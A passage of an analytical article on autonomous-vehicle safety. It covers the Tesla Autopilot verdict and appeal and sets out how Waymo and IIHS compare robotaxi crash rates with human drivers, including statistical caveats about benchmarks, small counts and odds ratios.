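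It is also unclear how much the marketing influenced the jurors. Wood Smith Henning & Berman, a law firm writing from the defence side, sees the punitive award as a sign that marketing evidence can strongly affect a jury. Cummings told the press that the jurors had punished Tesla for covering up data from the car. Tesla denies any cover-up, and Bloom had ruled that its handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages.

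The 33% is a share of blame, not an estimate of how much Autopilot or its marketing raised the chance of the crash. McGee may well have felt free to look down for longer because the car was steering, but no one can observe how he would have driven that evening without Autopilot, or if Tesla had advertised it modestly. The plaintiffs' argument about driver monitoring was somewhat stronger. Cummings thought the stricter lockout in Tesla's later recall would probably have barred McGee from using Autopilot that day.

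### Tesla's defence and the appeal

In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that McGee alone had caused the crash. It said he had overridden the cruise control's braking by pressing the accelerator, and that in its tests none of the top-rated cars of 2019 could have avoided the collision. It also said it had told drivers to stay attentive through the owner's manual, a screen message whenever they switched Autopilot on, and alerts while they drove.

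Tesla counted one audible alert and four visual warnings in the last 75 seconds before the crash. But according to the court's pre-trial order, McGee received no alerts in the last 66 seconds except a visual one when Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before impact. If both accounts are right, most of the warnings came more than a minute before impact.

Tesla also argued that any inadequacy in its warnings could not have caused the crash, because McGee never read the manual, and that Musk's statements were irrelevant, because McGee never heard them. This is a good answer to the theory that Tesla's publicity misled him directly, but it also means that the manual did nothing to keep him attentive. The alerts in the car did reach him, and after 23 strikeouts Tesla had reason to know that they were not working.

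Tesla accepted that "any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers", but argued that such features make many more people safer and that large awards would discourage carmakers from developing them. Whether the benefits outweigh the complacency depends on a fleet comparison that Tesla's own crash statistics do not settle.

Courts have accepted Tesla's emphasis on the driver's responsibility in other cases. Tesla won the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, in which the driver had been drinking, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. In 2025 a Florida appeals court rejected punitive damages in a case over the Delray Beach crash, noting that Tesla had "repeatedly warned against misuse". Benavides was the first of these trials in which the victim was a bystander, who had no chance to read Tesla's warnings or watch the road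 for the driver.

Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement offer in the Benavides case. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By then Tesla had settled at least four other Autopilot lawsuits, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

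The case then went to a federal appeals court, where it was still pending in July 2026. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reported that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court that month to throw out the verdict or to cut the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, which would reduce them from $200 million to about $128 million. They argued that excessive awards hold back useful innovation.

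In another case, brought by buyers over its promises about self-driving, Tesla has also questioned who heard its claims. It has asked an appeals court to stop the buyers from suing as a group, arguing that there is no proof that every buyer saw the statement at issue on its website, according to Law360's *Tesla Asks 9th Circ. To Decertify 'Full Self-Driving' Ad Class*.

### Product names in California

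California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla in 2022 of deceptive advertising, which it could do without connecting the advertising to a crash. An administrative law judge agreed that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading, and the department adopted the ruling in December 2025. Tesla faced a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars in the state unless it corrected its marketing.

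Tesla avoided the sales halt, Claims Journal (2026) reported in February. It had stopped using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and had earlier added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving. The ruling addressed what the names would lead a buyer to believe, which is easier to establish than their effect on drivers' attention.

The new wording removes one source of confusion, but it may have little effect on drivers. People can know that they must supervise the car and still expect too much of it, as the AutonoDrive group did. A new name also does not change what existing owners have learned from years of using the system.

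### Investigations of Full Self-Driving

In October 2024, NHTSA began examining how Tesla's FSD performs in fog, sun glare and other poor visibility, after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later it opened an investigation into cars that ran red lights or broke other traffic laws while using FSD.

These investigations concern how the software fails, whereas the 2024 Autopilot findings were mainly about supervision. Software failures are hard to separate from failures of supervision, because every crash under FSD also involves a driver who did not prevent it. Inattention is a more likely explanation when a car runs a clearly visible red light than when it crashes in dense fog or strong glare, where even an attentive driver might see the hazard too late.

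## How robotaxi crash rates are compared with those of human drivers

A robotaxi has no supervising driver to prevent crashes, so its record is easier to interpret than a supervised Tesla's. Researchers can compare it directly with human driving if they count the same kinds of crashes on the same kinds of roads. Waymo has published by far the most evidence, and in July 2026 IIHS, the insurers' research body, released its own comparison with a similar result. The two comparisons are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average driver in the same cities. A careful driver would be a harder standard to meet, and neither comparison gives a crash rate for any other company.

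### Waymo's method

Waymo counts only the miles its cars drive without a human driver, which came to 271.3 million through June 2026. Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area account for 89% of those miles, and Austin and Atlanta for the rest.

Waymo takes its crash counts from the reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated cars since 2021. Many describe contact so slight that most people wouldn't report it to the police. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by 1 mph or more. Waymo therefore bases its main comparisons on crashes that hurt someone or set off an airbag. It counts a crash as "serious injury or worse" if the police report records an incapacitating injury or a death.

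The human benchmark comes from state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven. Waymo restricts both to passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the counties where it operates. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because when two human drivers collide, the total mileage includes the miles driven by both vehicles. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the lower figure would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

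Waymo also adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Suppose that people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. A robotaxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown needs a higher benchmark than the city average:

city average: 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8 crashes per million miles

adjusted benchmark: 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.8 crashes per million miles

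Finally, Waymo corrects for injury crashes that people never report to police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Waymo applies this correction only to its "any injury" comparison.

The table shows the results through June 2026. The counts were calculated from Waymo's percentages and how many fewer crashes its cars had than the benchmark.

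| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

The 95% figure is based on only three crashes. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance. Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" when it cannot obtain the police report in time, and three additional serious crashes would lower the reduction to 90%. The any-injury figure is less sensitive to single crashes but depends on the correction for unreported ones. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74%.

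Waymo's researchers have described the method in peer-reviewed papers. The first large one, *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues), covered 7.1 million miles and found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers. Its successor, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It sorted crashes into 11 types, such as collisions at intersections and collisions with pedestrians, and compared each with its own human benchmark. Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website.

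Peer reviewers can judge whether a method is sound and whether the conclusions follow from the results, but they do not normally audit a company's mileage logs. An opinion article in Streetsblog NYC (2026) objected that Waymo employs all ten authors behind its claim of being at least 80% safer. Their employment is a reason to want an outside check, which IIHS provided three months later.

### The IIHS study

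In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) accounted for unreported crashes by removing the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would probably not have reported, rather than by raising the human rate.

The researchers began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 separate incidents. They excluded 239 that happened off public roads, involved a car under manual control or were not really crashes, such as a parking barrier striking a car. Two more had no usable description, which left 736.

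The three authors read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They disregarded the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. An airbag deployment always counted as reportable, but a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene usually did not. At least two of the three had to agree on each judgment, and they discussed any disagreements. They judged 80 crashes reportable and 79 possibly reportable, and counted both groups.

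Of these 159 crashes, 64 involved a Waymo car with no human driver. Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without one, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. For crashes that injured someone, Waymo's rate of 0.28 was 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

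When one data set is much larger than the other, the precision of a comparison depends almost entirely on the smaller one. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* objected that people had driven 222 billion miles and Waymo only 50 million, but Waymo's 64 crashes are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for a gap this large.

Jalopnik was right to point out how much sorting the researchers had to do. After the exclusions, Waymo still had 372 driverless crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% more than the human rate. The favourable result depends on the researchers' judgement that 308 of those crashes were too minor for most people to report. The researchers worked from descriptions written by the companies, nearly all of them partly redacted.

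To test that judgement, Teoh and colleagues checked the federal data for any police involvement. They found it in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of those they had called unreportable. If 16% of Waymo's 308 excluded crashes belonged in the count, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44% below the human rate. If the possible crashes were left out instead, it would be 88% below. The exact percentage is therefore uncertain, but Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if about 203 of the 372 crashes were reportable, more than three times as many as they counted.

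IIHS is independent of Waymo, but Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo researchers and others on a checklist of good practice for such studies. The agreement between the two methods is more reassuring than either team's independence, because Waymo adjusted the human crash rate upward and IIHS adjusted the robotaxi crash count downward, yet they found almost the same reduction in injury crashes.

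### Differences between the cities

Across the four urban areas in the IIHS study, Phoenix accounted for 56% of Waymo's miles but only 43% of human drivers' miles. Human drivers crash more often in Phoenix than in the other three areas, so this difference could have distorted the overall comparison.

Teoh and colleagues publish the mileage and crash rates needed to check this, but not the calculation. The last column of the table shows Waymo's miles in each area multiplied by the human crash rate there.

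| Urban area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 4.63 | 130.6 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 2.40 | 38.5 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 4.01 | 20.7 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.48 | 1.9 |
| Total | 50.0 | 64 | | 191.7 |

Human drivers would have had about 192 crashes if they had driven as many miles as Waymo in each area. Waymo had 64, or 67% fewer, so the mix of cities explains almost none of the difference between Waymo's crash rate and that of human drivers.

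This calculation still depends heavily on Phoenix. Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause more than $300 in damage, compared with $1,000 in California and Texas, so its police records may include more minor crashes by human drivers. Excluding Phoenix, Waymo had 33 crashes, 46% fewer than the expected total of about 61.

The San Francisco comparison probably errs in the other direction. Waymo's cars drove mostly within the city, but the human figures cover an urban area that includes Oakland and other places around the bay. Waymo's adjusted benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.27. Without Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, its benchmark would still be about 4.6, so most of the gap must come from other choices, chiefly which streets to include and how much weight to give each.

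If Waymo's benchmark is closer to the truth, the 35% reduction that IIHS found for all reportable crashes in San Francisco underestimates the true reduction. But the benchmark can more than triple depending on the choice of streets, which is a reason to doubt the exact percentage for any city.

### Slower streets, newer cars and drunk drivers

Henry Liu, an engineer who leads the University of Michigan's transportation technology centre, thinks it is unfair to compare Waymo's cars with people who regularly use highways and fast main roads. He said Waymo had driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*). Waymo and IIHS both exclude freeways from the human figures, which partly answers his objection. But on the remaining roads, 48% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was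 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human crashes.

Nobody has the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for differences in road speed, and it is unclear whether these differences favour Waymo or human drivers. Crashes tend to be more frequent in dense districts, so slow city streets may make Waymo's overall rate look worse, but crashes on faster roads are usually more severe. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied to Liu that San Francisco's streets are more dangerous than the average American road. That is a good reply to anyone using a national benchmark, but it does not show how Waymo would compare with human drivers on a fast suburban road.

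Waymo's vehicles, like Tesla's, are newer than average, which might partly explain their lower crash rate. In response to this objection, Waymo cites a study it carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, which compared its liability claims with those of people driving the latest generation of cars. Teoh and colleagues list that study among those consistent with their own result. The study was not independent of Waymo, and liability claims do not measure quite the same thing as crashes. Still, for vehicle age alone to explain the gap that IIHS found, ordinary drivers in new cars would have to crash about a third as often as the average driver.

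The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Streetsblog SF (2026) called "safer than humans" better than nothing but still "an unpleasant concept". Teoh and colleagues accept that a robotaxi can crash less often than people do without being "safe", and that one could reasonably compare it with how well a person is able to drive. Waymo answers that comparing its cars with the average shows what happens when they replace the driving people actually do.

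Some invented numbers show how much the choice might matter. If impaired drivers cover 2% of the miles but have 20% of the crashes, the rate for everyone else is:

4.06 × (1 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.02) = 3.31 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate of 1.28 would still be 61% lower than 3.31. A sober, attentive and experienced driver might do much better than 3.31, but police records do not include how many miles such people drive, so researchers cannot calculate their crash rate. Some of Waymo's other research compares its system with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. This tests how well the system avoids particular collisions but does not produce a crash rate. The public data therefore do not show whether Waymo's cars crash less than careful people do.

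### Cars with nobody to injure

Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who criticised Tesla's statistics, told Zipper that he would expect robotaxis to cause only a third as much harm to their occupants as ordinary taxis, because they carry fewer people. He assumed that both have one passenger half the time, so a robotaxi averages 0.5 occupants and a taxi, including its driver, averages 1.5.

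This objection affects the injury figures but not the comparison of 1.28 crashes with 4.06, which includes crashes that hurt nobody. Of the 31 crashes involving empty cars, 25 caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 involving occupied cars. The other 21 crashes in the two groups caused an injury or left it unclear whether anyone was hurt. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 75% below the human rate. If the empty cars' crashes had turned out like those of the occupied cars, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21, and the reduction would have been 66%. This estimate is rough because there were so few crashes, but empty cars seem to explain a modest part of the difference in injuries.

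The Argument uses airbag deployments as another check, because airbags can fire in an empty car. By Waymo's figures, crashes in which an airbag fired in any vehicle were 82% less common than in the human benchmark, the same reduction as for injuries. The Argument also suggests that most serious injuries on city streets happen to pedestrians and motorcyclists, who are equally exposed whether or not the robotaxi has a passenger.

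Teoh and colleagues note that having fewer people at risk could count as a real benefit. That benefit would shrink or disappear if robotaxis added enough traffic, because an empty car on its way to a customer can still hit someone.

### Mileage, remote staff and software updates

NHTSA requires Waymo to report its crashes but not its mileage. IIHS took the mileage for its independent study from Waymo's 2025 paper, so the study depends on a number the company chose to publish. If Waymo overstated its mileage, its crash rate would look too low, but to hide a rate equal to the human average, it would have had to drive about 16 million miles and report 50 million. An exaggeration that large seems unlikely because Waymo publishes its mileage city by city and many people can see its cars on the road.

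Liu told Zipper that he had seen no "unbiased, transparent analysis" and lacked the raw data. Waymo disputed this, since anyone can download its crash lists and the miles it drives in each part of a city. The IIHS study, published six months later, largely provides the outside analysis Liu asked for, but not the controlled experiments he also wanted. Those would account for weather and road conditions and show more about how the cars perform in situations they rarely encounter.

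Mary Cummings, who testified against Tesla in the Benavides case, argues that a company should not call its cars safe without disclosing what its remote staff do. Waymo told Zipper that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry practice, but an audit of procedures does not show how many crashes the staff prevent.

The lack of that information matters less for judging Waymo's past record than the lack of data on drivers' interventions does for judging Tesla's. Waymo's crash rate already reflects the work of its remote staff, who are part of the service that people on the street encounter. The rate could change if the company expanded faster than it hired remote staff.

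More broadly, Koopman objects that crash statistics describe the past, while the software and its surroundings keep changing. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to an engineers' mailing list, Koopman (2025) warns that every software update may invalidate earlier experience, and that human crash rates vary widely with circumstances and are hard to determine. He told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates. Waymo replied that it tests each major update thoroughly, on roads and in simulation, before release.

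Waymo's results have been fairly stable. Its injury-crash rate was 85% below the human benchmark in the study of 7.1 million miles and 82% below it in the latest figures, although the cities and details of the benchmark changed in between. Teoh and colleagues also found reductions similar to those in earlier studies of Waymo, and took this as a sign that the company had maintained its level of safety as its technology developed. These findings suggest that Waymo's past record still has some value after an update, although they do not guarantee that the next update will be safe.

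If a software update made robotaxis crash more often, the increase would be noticed sooner in common crashes than in rare ones. Waymo's total mileage rose from 127 million miles in September 2025 to 271 million in June 2026, or about 16 million a month. At the rate IIHS found, its cars would have about 20 reportable crashes a month, so anyone counting them would soon notice if they doubled. Serious-injury crashes have occurred only about once every 90 million miles. If an update made them five times as common, there would be roughly one a month, and it could take many months to distinguish that from bad luck.

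In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman write that a low crash rate is necessary but that people also expect careful and competent driving. For example, people do not want a robotaxi to run a red light, even if it hits nothing. This view of what safety should include could be right even if Waymo's statistics are sound.

### Deaths

Nobody yet has enough data to say whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, has acknowledged this. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take about 2 billion miles of driving.

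Zipper reported a calculation that seemed unfavourable to Waymo. The company had two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, or about one for every 64 million, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each death. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, called miles per death "the most accurate measure of safety that we have".

The Argument found that Zipper had measured deaths per mile driven for people, but how often each vehicle was in a fatal crash for Waymo. If two cars each drive 100,000 miles and then collide, killing one person, the first measure gives one death per 200,000 miles and the second gives one fatal crash per 100,000 miles. Using the second measure for both, The Argument calculated that human-driven vehicles have one fatal crash for every 56 million miles each travels. Koopman prefers to divide each death by the number of vehicles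 in the crash, which gives Waymo just under half a death over the 127 million miles.

The IIHS data are a closer match because they cover only non-freeway roads in four areas where Waymo operates. Human-driven vehicles there were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about once every 45 million miles. After 220 million miles, Waymo had still been involved in only two, compared with about five expected at the human rate. A fleet with the human rate would have two or fewer about 14% of the time by chance, so this is encouraging but weak evidence.

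According to press accounts, Waymo's cars did not cause either crash. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes one of them. A Tesla driver going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of the struck cars bumped an empty Waymo waiting in the line. In the other crash, a motorcyclist ran into a Waymo, and a different vehicle then hit him.

Waymo and IIHS count crashes regardless of fault in their main comparisons. In *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes*, Koopman objects to people saying that robotaxis have had "no fatal crashes" when they mean none that were the robotaxi's fault. Counting every crash includes those in which the robotaxi was standing still, which can seem unfair, but it avoids arguments about blame, and the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was stopped.

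### New York's professional drivers

Robotaxis mostly compete with taxis and services such as Uber, so one might compare them with professional drivers. The Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program at Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving in New York, made this comparison in July 2026. According to Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion*, Waymo's cars nationwide had 67% fewer injury crashes per mile than New York's for-hire vehicles, but 1.5 times the rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

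The second finding made headlines. It compared three Waymo crashes in about 220 million miles with 16 crashes in 1.75 billion miles by New York's for-hire fleet:

Waymo: 3 ÷ 220 = 0.014 per million miles

for-hire vehicles: 16 ÷ 1,750 = 0.009 per million miles

An article in City Journal, a policy magazine, pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the data could not show which rate was really higher. One of the three Waymo crashes was the bump at the red light in San Francisco.

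City Journal also found a more serious problem with the number 16. For most New York vehicles, the researchers used police records and a broad definition of serious injury that included concussions and fractures. For taxis and Ubers, they used figures from the city's taxi regulator, which counts only injuries that are life-threatening or likely to cause lasting disability. As a result, the city as a whole had about 13 killed-or-seriously-injured crashes for every fatal one, but the for-hire fleet had almost exactly one, which would mean that for-hire drivers hardly ever seriously injured anyone without also killing someone.

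If for-hire vehicles had the same ratio as the rest of the city, they would have had about 190 such crashes, and Waymo's rate would be about an eighth of theirs. City Journal offered this as a simple assumption. Nobody counted 190 crashes, so this estimate should not replace the original figure.

By early August the researchers had retracted their safety comparison. *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026) now has an editor's note quoting their explanation, which cites "data discrepancies" in the city's definitions and its records of serious for-hire crashes. The summary on Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now calls Waymo's preliminary safety record "encouraging". The retracted analysis also included a figure favourable to Waymo, 67% fewer injury crashes, so Waymo's supporters should be careful with it too.

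The retraction does not undermine the argument for comparing robotaxis with professional drivers, and Open Plans still recommends doing so. It is unclear whether that benchmark would be harder for Waymo to beat than one based on everyday drivers. Open Plans maintains that for-hire drivers are safer than everyday drivers, but City Journal reports that the original analysis found slightly higher injury-crash rates for Uber and Lyft drivers than for other New Yorkers, and even higher rates for yellow taxis. Waymo says it would welcome such comparisons but that no public source gives both crashes and mileage for professional drivers across a wide range of outcomes. However, Teoh and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark that University of Michigan researchers built from human ride-hail driving, and they consider their own results consistent with it.

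### Other companies and other cities

IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company published the necessary mileage. The IIHS sample included 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, 41 of them with no human driver in the car. The researchers judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough for a person to report, about twice Waymo's 18%. The higher share could mean that Cruise's crashes were worse or just that it had fewer trivial ones.

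Zoox, which Amazon owns, and Tesla opened robotaxi services to the public in 2025, after the study period. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper there was too little data on either to draw conclusions.

More mileage from Waymo cannot fill these gaps. Each company has its own software, sensors, remote staff and rules about where its cars may go, so one company's crash rate is not evidence of another's. Koopman and The Argument agree on this, although they disagree about how much Waymo has proved. Tesla owners have even less reason to rely on Waymo's record, because FSD still requires them to watch the road.

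Waymo's record may not carry over fully to new cities either. The cities in its comparison get little snow, and Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where Waymo expands next. In its response to the Schwartz report, Waymo also cautioned against extrapolating its safety performance "from one place to another".

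## How a low average can hide a dangerous failure

A crash rate averages over all of a fleet's driving, from empty streets at noon to crowded junctions in the rain. An automated system can therefore crash much less often than human drivers overall but much more often in one particular situation. Such a fault is hard to find in crash totals because a situation that makes up a tiny part of the mileage adds few crashes.

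### The parts of a crash rate

The overall crash rate is a weighted sum. For each kind of situation, multiply its share of the miles by the crash rate there, then add the results:

overall crash rate = sum of (share of miles × crash rate in that situation)

Suppose people crash four times per million miles in every situation, and an automated system crashes 1.2 times per million miles in every situation but one. In that situation, which makes up 0.1% of its miles, it crashes 100 times per million miles, perhaps because it misreads a police officer who is directing traffic by hand.

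system: 0.999 × 1.2 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.3 crashes per million miles

The system looks about two-thirds safer than people, although it is 25 times worse than they are whenever an officer directs traffic.

Over 50 million miles, roughly the distance in the IIHS study of Waymo, this system would have about 65 crashes, five of them in the faulty situation. Without the fault it would have about 60. A count of that size commonly varies by about eight through chance alone, so the total would not reveal the fault. The system's overall crash rate would match the human rate only if it crashed about 2,800 times per million miles in the faulty situation, or once every 360 miles.

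Researchers cannot calculate the crash rate for one situation without knowing the miles driven in it. Teoh and colleagues found that 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes, but they did not know how many miles were driven in the dark. The higher share could mean that the cars are worse at night than by day, or just that robotaxis do more of their driving at night than people do.

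### Small rows in the IIHS study

The IIHS study does give rates for some parts of the total, including crash types and cities, and the table shows six of them. Expected crashes are those human drivers would have had over Waymo's mileage, calculated from the study's crash rates for humans. A ratio above 1 means Waymo did worse.

| Part of the total | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
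|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with cyclists | 3 | 2.5 | 1.19 | 0.38–3.69 |
| All crashes in Austin | 2 | 1.9 | 1.03 | 0.26–4.1 |
| Crashes with pedestrians | 1 | 4.2 | 0.24 | 0.03–1.69 |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 2 | 21.7 | 0.09 | 0.02–0.37 |
| Being hit from behind | 13 | 21.7 | 0.60 | 0.35–1.03 |
| Side-on and angled collisions | 23 | 58.9 | 0.39 | 0.26–0.59 |

Waymo's crash rate with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate. With one crash fewer, it would have been 21% lower. The interval is wide because human crashes are so numerous that nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's few. A good approximation is:

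interval = ratio ÷ and × e^(1.96 / √number of Waymo crashes)

For all 64 of Waymo's crashes the factor is only 1.28, but for the three with cyclists it is 3.1, which gives the published range of 0.38 to 3.69. That range is compatible with Waymo's cars having anything from 62% fewer crashes with cyclists than human drivers have to nearly four times as many.

Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3% higher than the human rate, based on two crashes in 555,000 miles. Even if its cars outperformed people in Austin by as much as they did overall, they would have two or more crashes over that distance about 13% of the time. The interval for Austin, from the same approximation, runs from about a quarter of the human rate to four times it.

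These two rows are evidence of neither danger nor safety. Someone who says that Waymo is safe for cyclists because its total is low has assumed that the total applies to cyclists. The favourable pedestrian row is just as inconclusive because it rests on a single crash. A row is informative when researchers would expect many crashes at the human rate, even if the system has few. For example, Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind only twice, which is a strong result because human drivers would have done so about 22 times.

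Two details make the cyclist row less worrying. NHTSA requires companies to report even very slight contact with cyclists, which people often would not report to the police. Across all companies, Teoh and colleagues judged only one cyclist crash clearly reportable and four possibly reportable, so at least two of Waymo's three were only possibly reportable.

Larger data sets also show fewer crashes that injure cyclists. Waymo's study of 56.7 million miles, only slightly more than IIHS covered, found 82% fewer than its human benchmark, and by September 2026 Waymo put the reduction at 86% over about 270 million miles. These are the company's own figures and count only crashes with injuries, whereas the IIHS row includes crashes that hurt nobody. Even so, they make a serious hidden problem with cyclists unlikely.

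Results for individual cities also become clearer as mileage grows. After 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, Waymo reported 86% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark, a statistically significant difference. By March 2026, Waymo had driven 15.8 million miles in Austin, 28 times as many as in the IIHS row, so readers no longer need to rely on those two crashes.

The more rows a study has, the more likely some will look good or bad by luck, so a critic who quotes only the cyclist row makes the same mistake as a company that quotes only its best row. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, warn in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that growing data make it easier to wait for a convenient result and report only that one. They recommend that companies and regulators publish their benchmarks before the miles accumulate.

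### Dawn, dusk and turning

The best-known evidence of a hidden weakness comes from Abdel-Aty and Ding's *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). They collected 2,100 crashes of automated vehicles, about half involving Level 4 systems and half Level 2, and about 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles in California. In their main analysis, they matched each of 548 Level 4 crashes with five human-driven crashes on the same type of road, at the same place or within five miles, and controlled for the day of the week and time of day. They then used a statistical model to estimate which features distinguished the automated crashes from the human ones.

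The table gives some of Abdel-Aty and Ding's odds ratios, along with the raw shares from their supplement. The human shares cover the whole human sample, not just the matched crashes.

| Feature of the crash | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval | Share of automated crashes | Share of human crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dawn or dusk | 5.25 | 2.55–10.79 | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| Vehicle was turning | 1.99 | 1.42–2.78 | 10.8% | 10.5% |
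| Rain | 0.34 | 0.20–0.58 | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Rear-end collision | 0.46 | 0.32–0.66 | 48.2% | 45.3% |
| Vehicle ran off the road | 0.02 | 0.01–0.05 | 1.8% | 1.7% |

Abdel-Aty and Ding conclude that automated vehicles are generally safer than human-driven ones but crash 5.25 times as often at dawn or dusk and about twice as often when turning. They suggest that changing light interferes with the sensors and that turning requires more awareness of other traffic. The first explanation is plausible, since IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* notes that a self-driving car can behave very differently on the same road at different times of day, possibly because of the angle of the sun.

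But the study compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles, so it cannot show how often either kind of vehicle crashes at dusk. Suppose people have 100 crashes over some distance, five of them at dusk, and an automated system has 20 over the same distance, three of them at dusk:

odds ratio = (3 ÷ 17) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) = 3.4

The odds ratio is well above 1, even though the system had fewer crashes at dusk than people did. A high ratio can simply mean that the system's advantage is smaller at dusk than at other times. Abdel-Aty and Ding acknowledge in their supplement that a direct comparison is "still not viable" because the two groups' mileage differs so much.

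The dawn and dusk result is also fragile. Only about 14 of the 548 automated crashes happened at dawn or dusk, a smaller share than among human crashes, so the high ratio appears only after matching and adjustment. Matching by time of day largely fixes how light it is, so the estimate relies on comparisons such as a summer crash with a winter crash at the same hour. Adjustment can legitimately reverse a raw difference, but a fivefold effect based on so few crashes needs confirmation from other data.

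The automated and human crashes may not be comparable. California required companies testing automated cars to report crashes with any amount of damage, while the human crashes came from police records. The wider data also include crashes in which a person was driving the automated car. When an automated car hit a human-driven vehicle from behind, it was in manual mode in 72% of cases. If manual crashes remained among the 548, part of the result describes human test drivers. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study compares safety of autonomous vehicles versus human-driven vehicles* (2024), Luis Ignacio Hojas of the Polytechnic University of Madrid praised the data but said that the statistical approach "blurs the specific problems" and does not describe the systems in detail.

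More recent data on turning look better for driverless cars. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 by type and compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes were also relatively rare.

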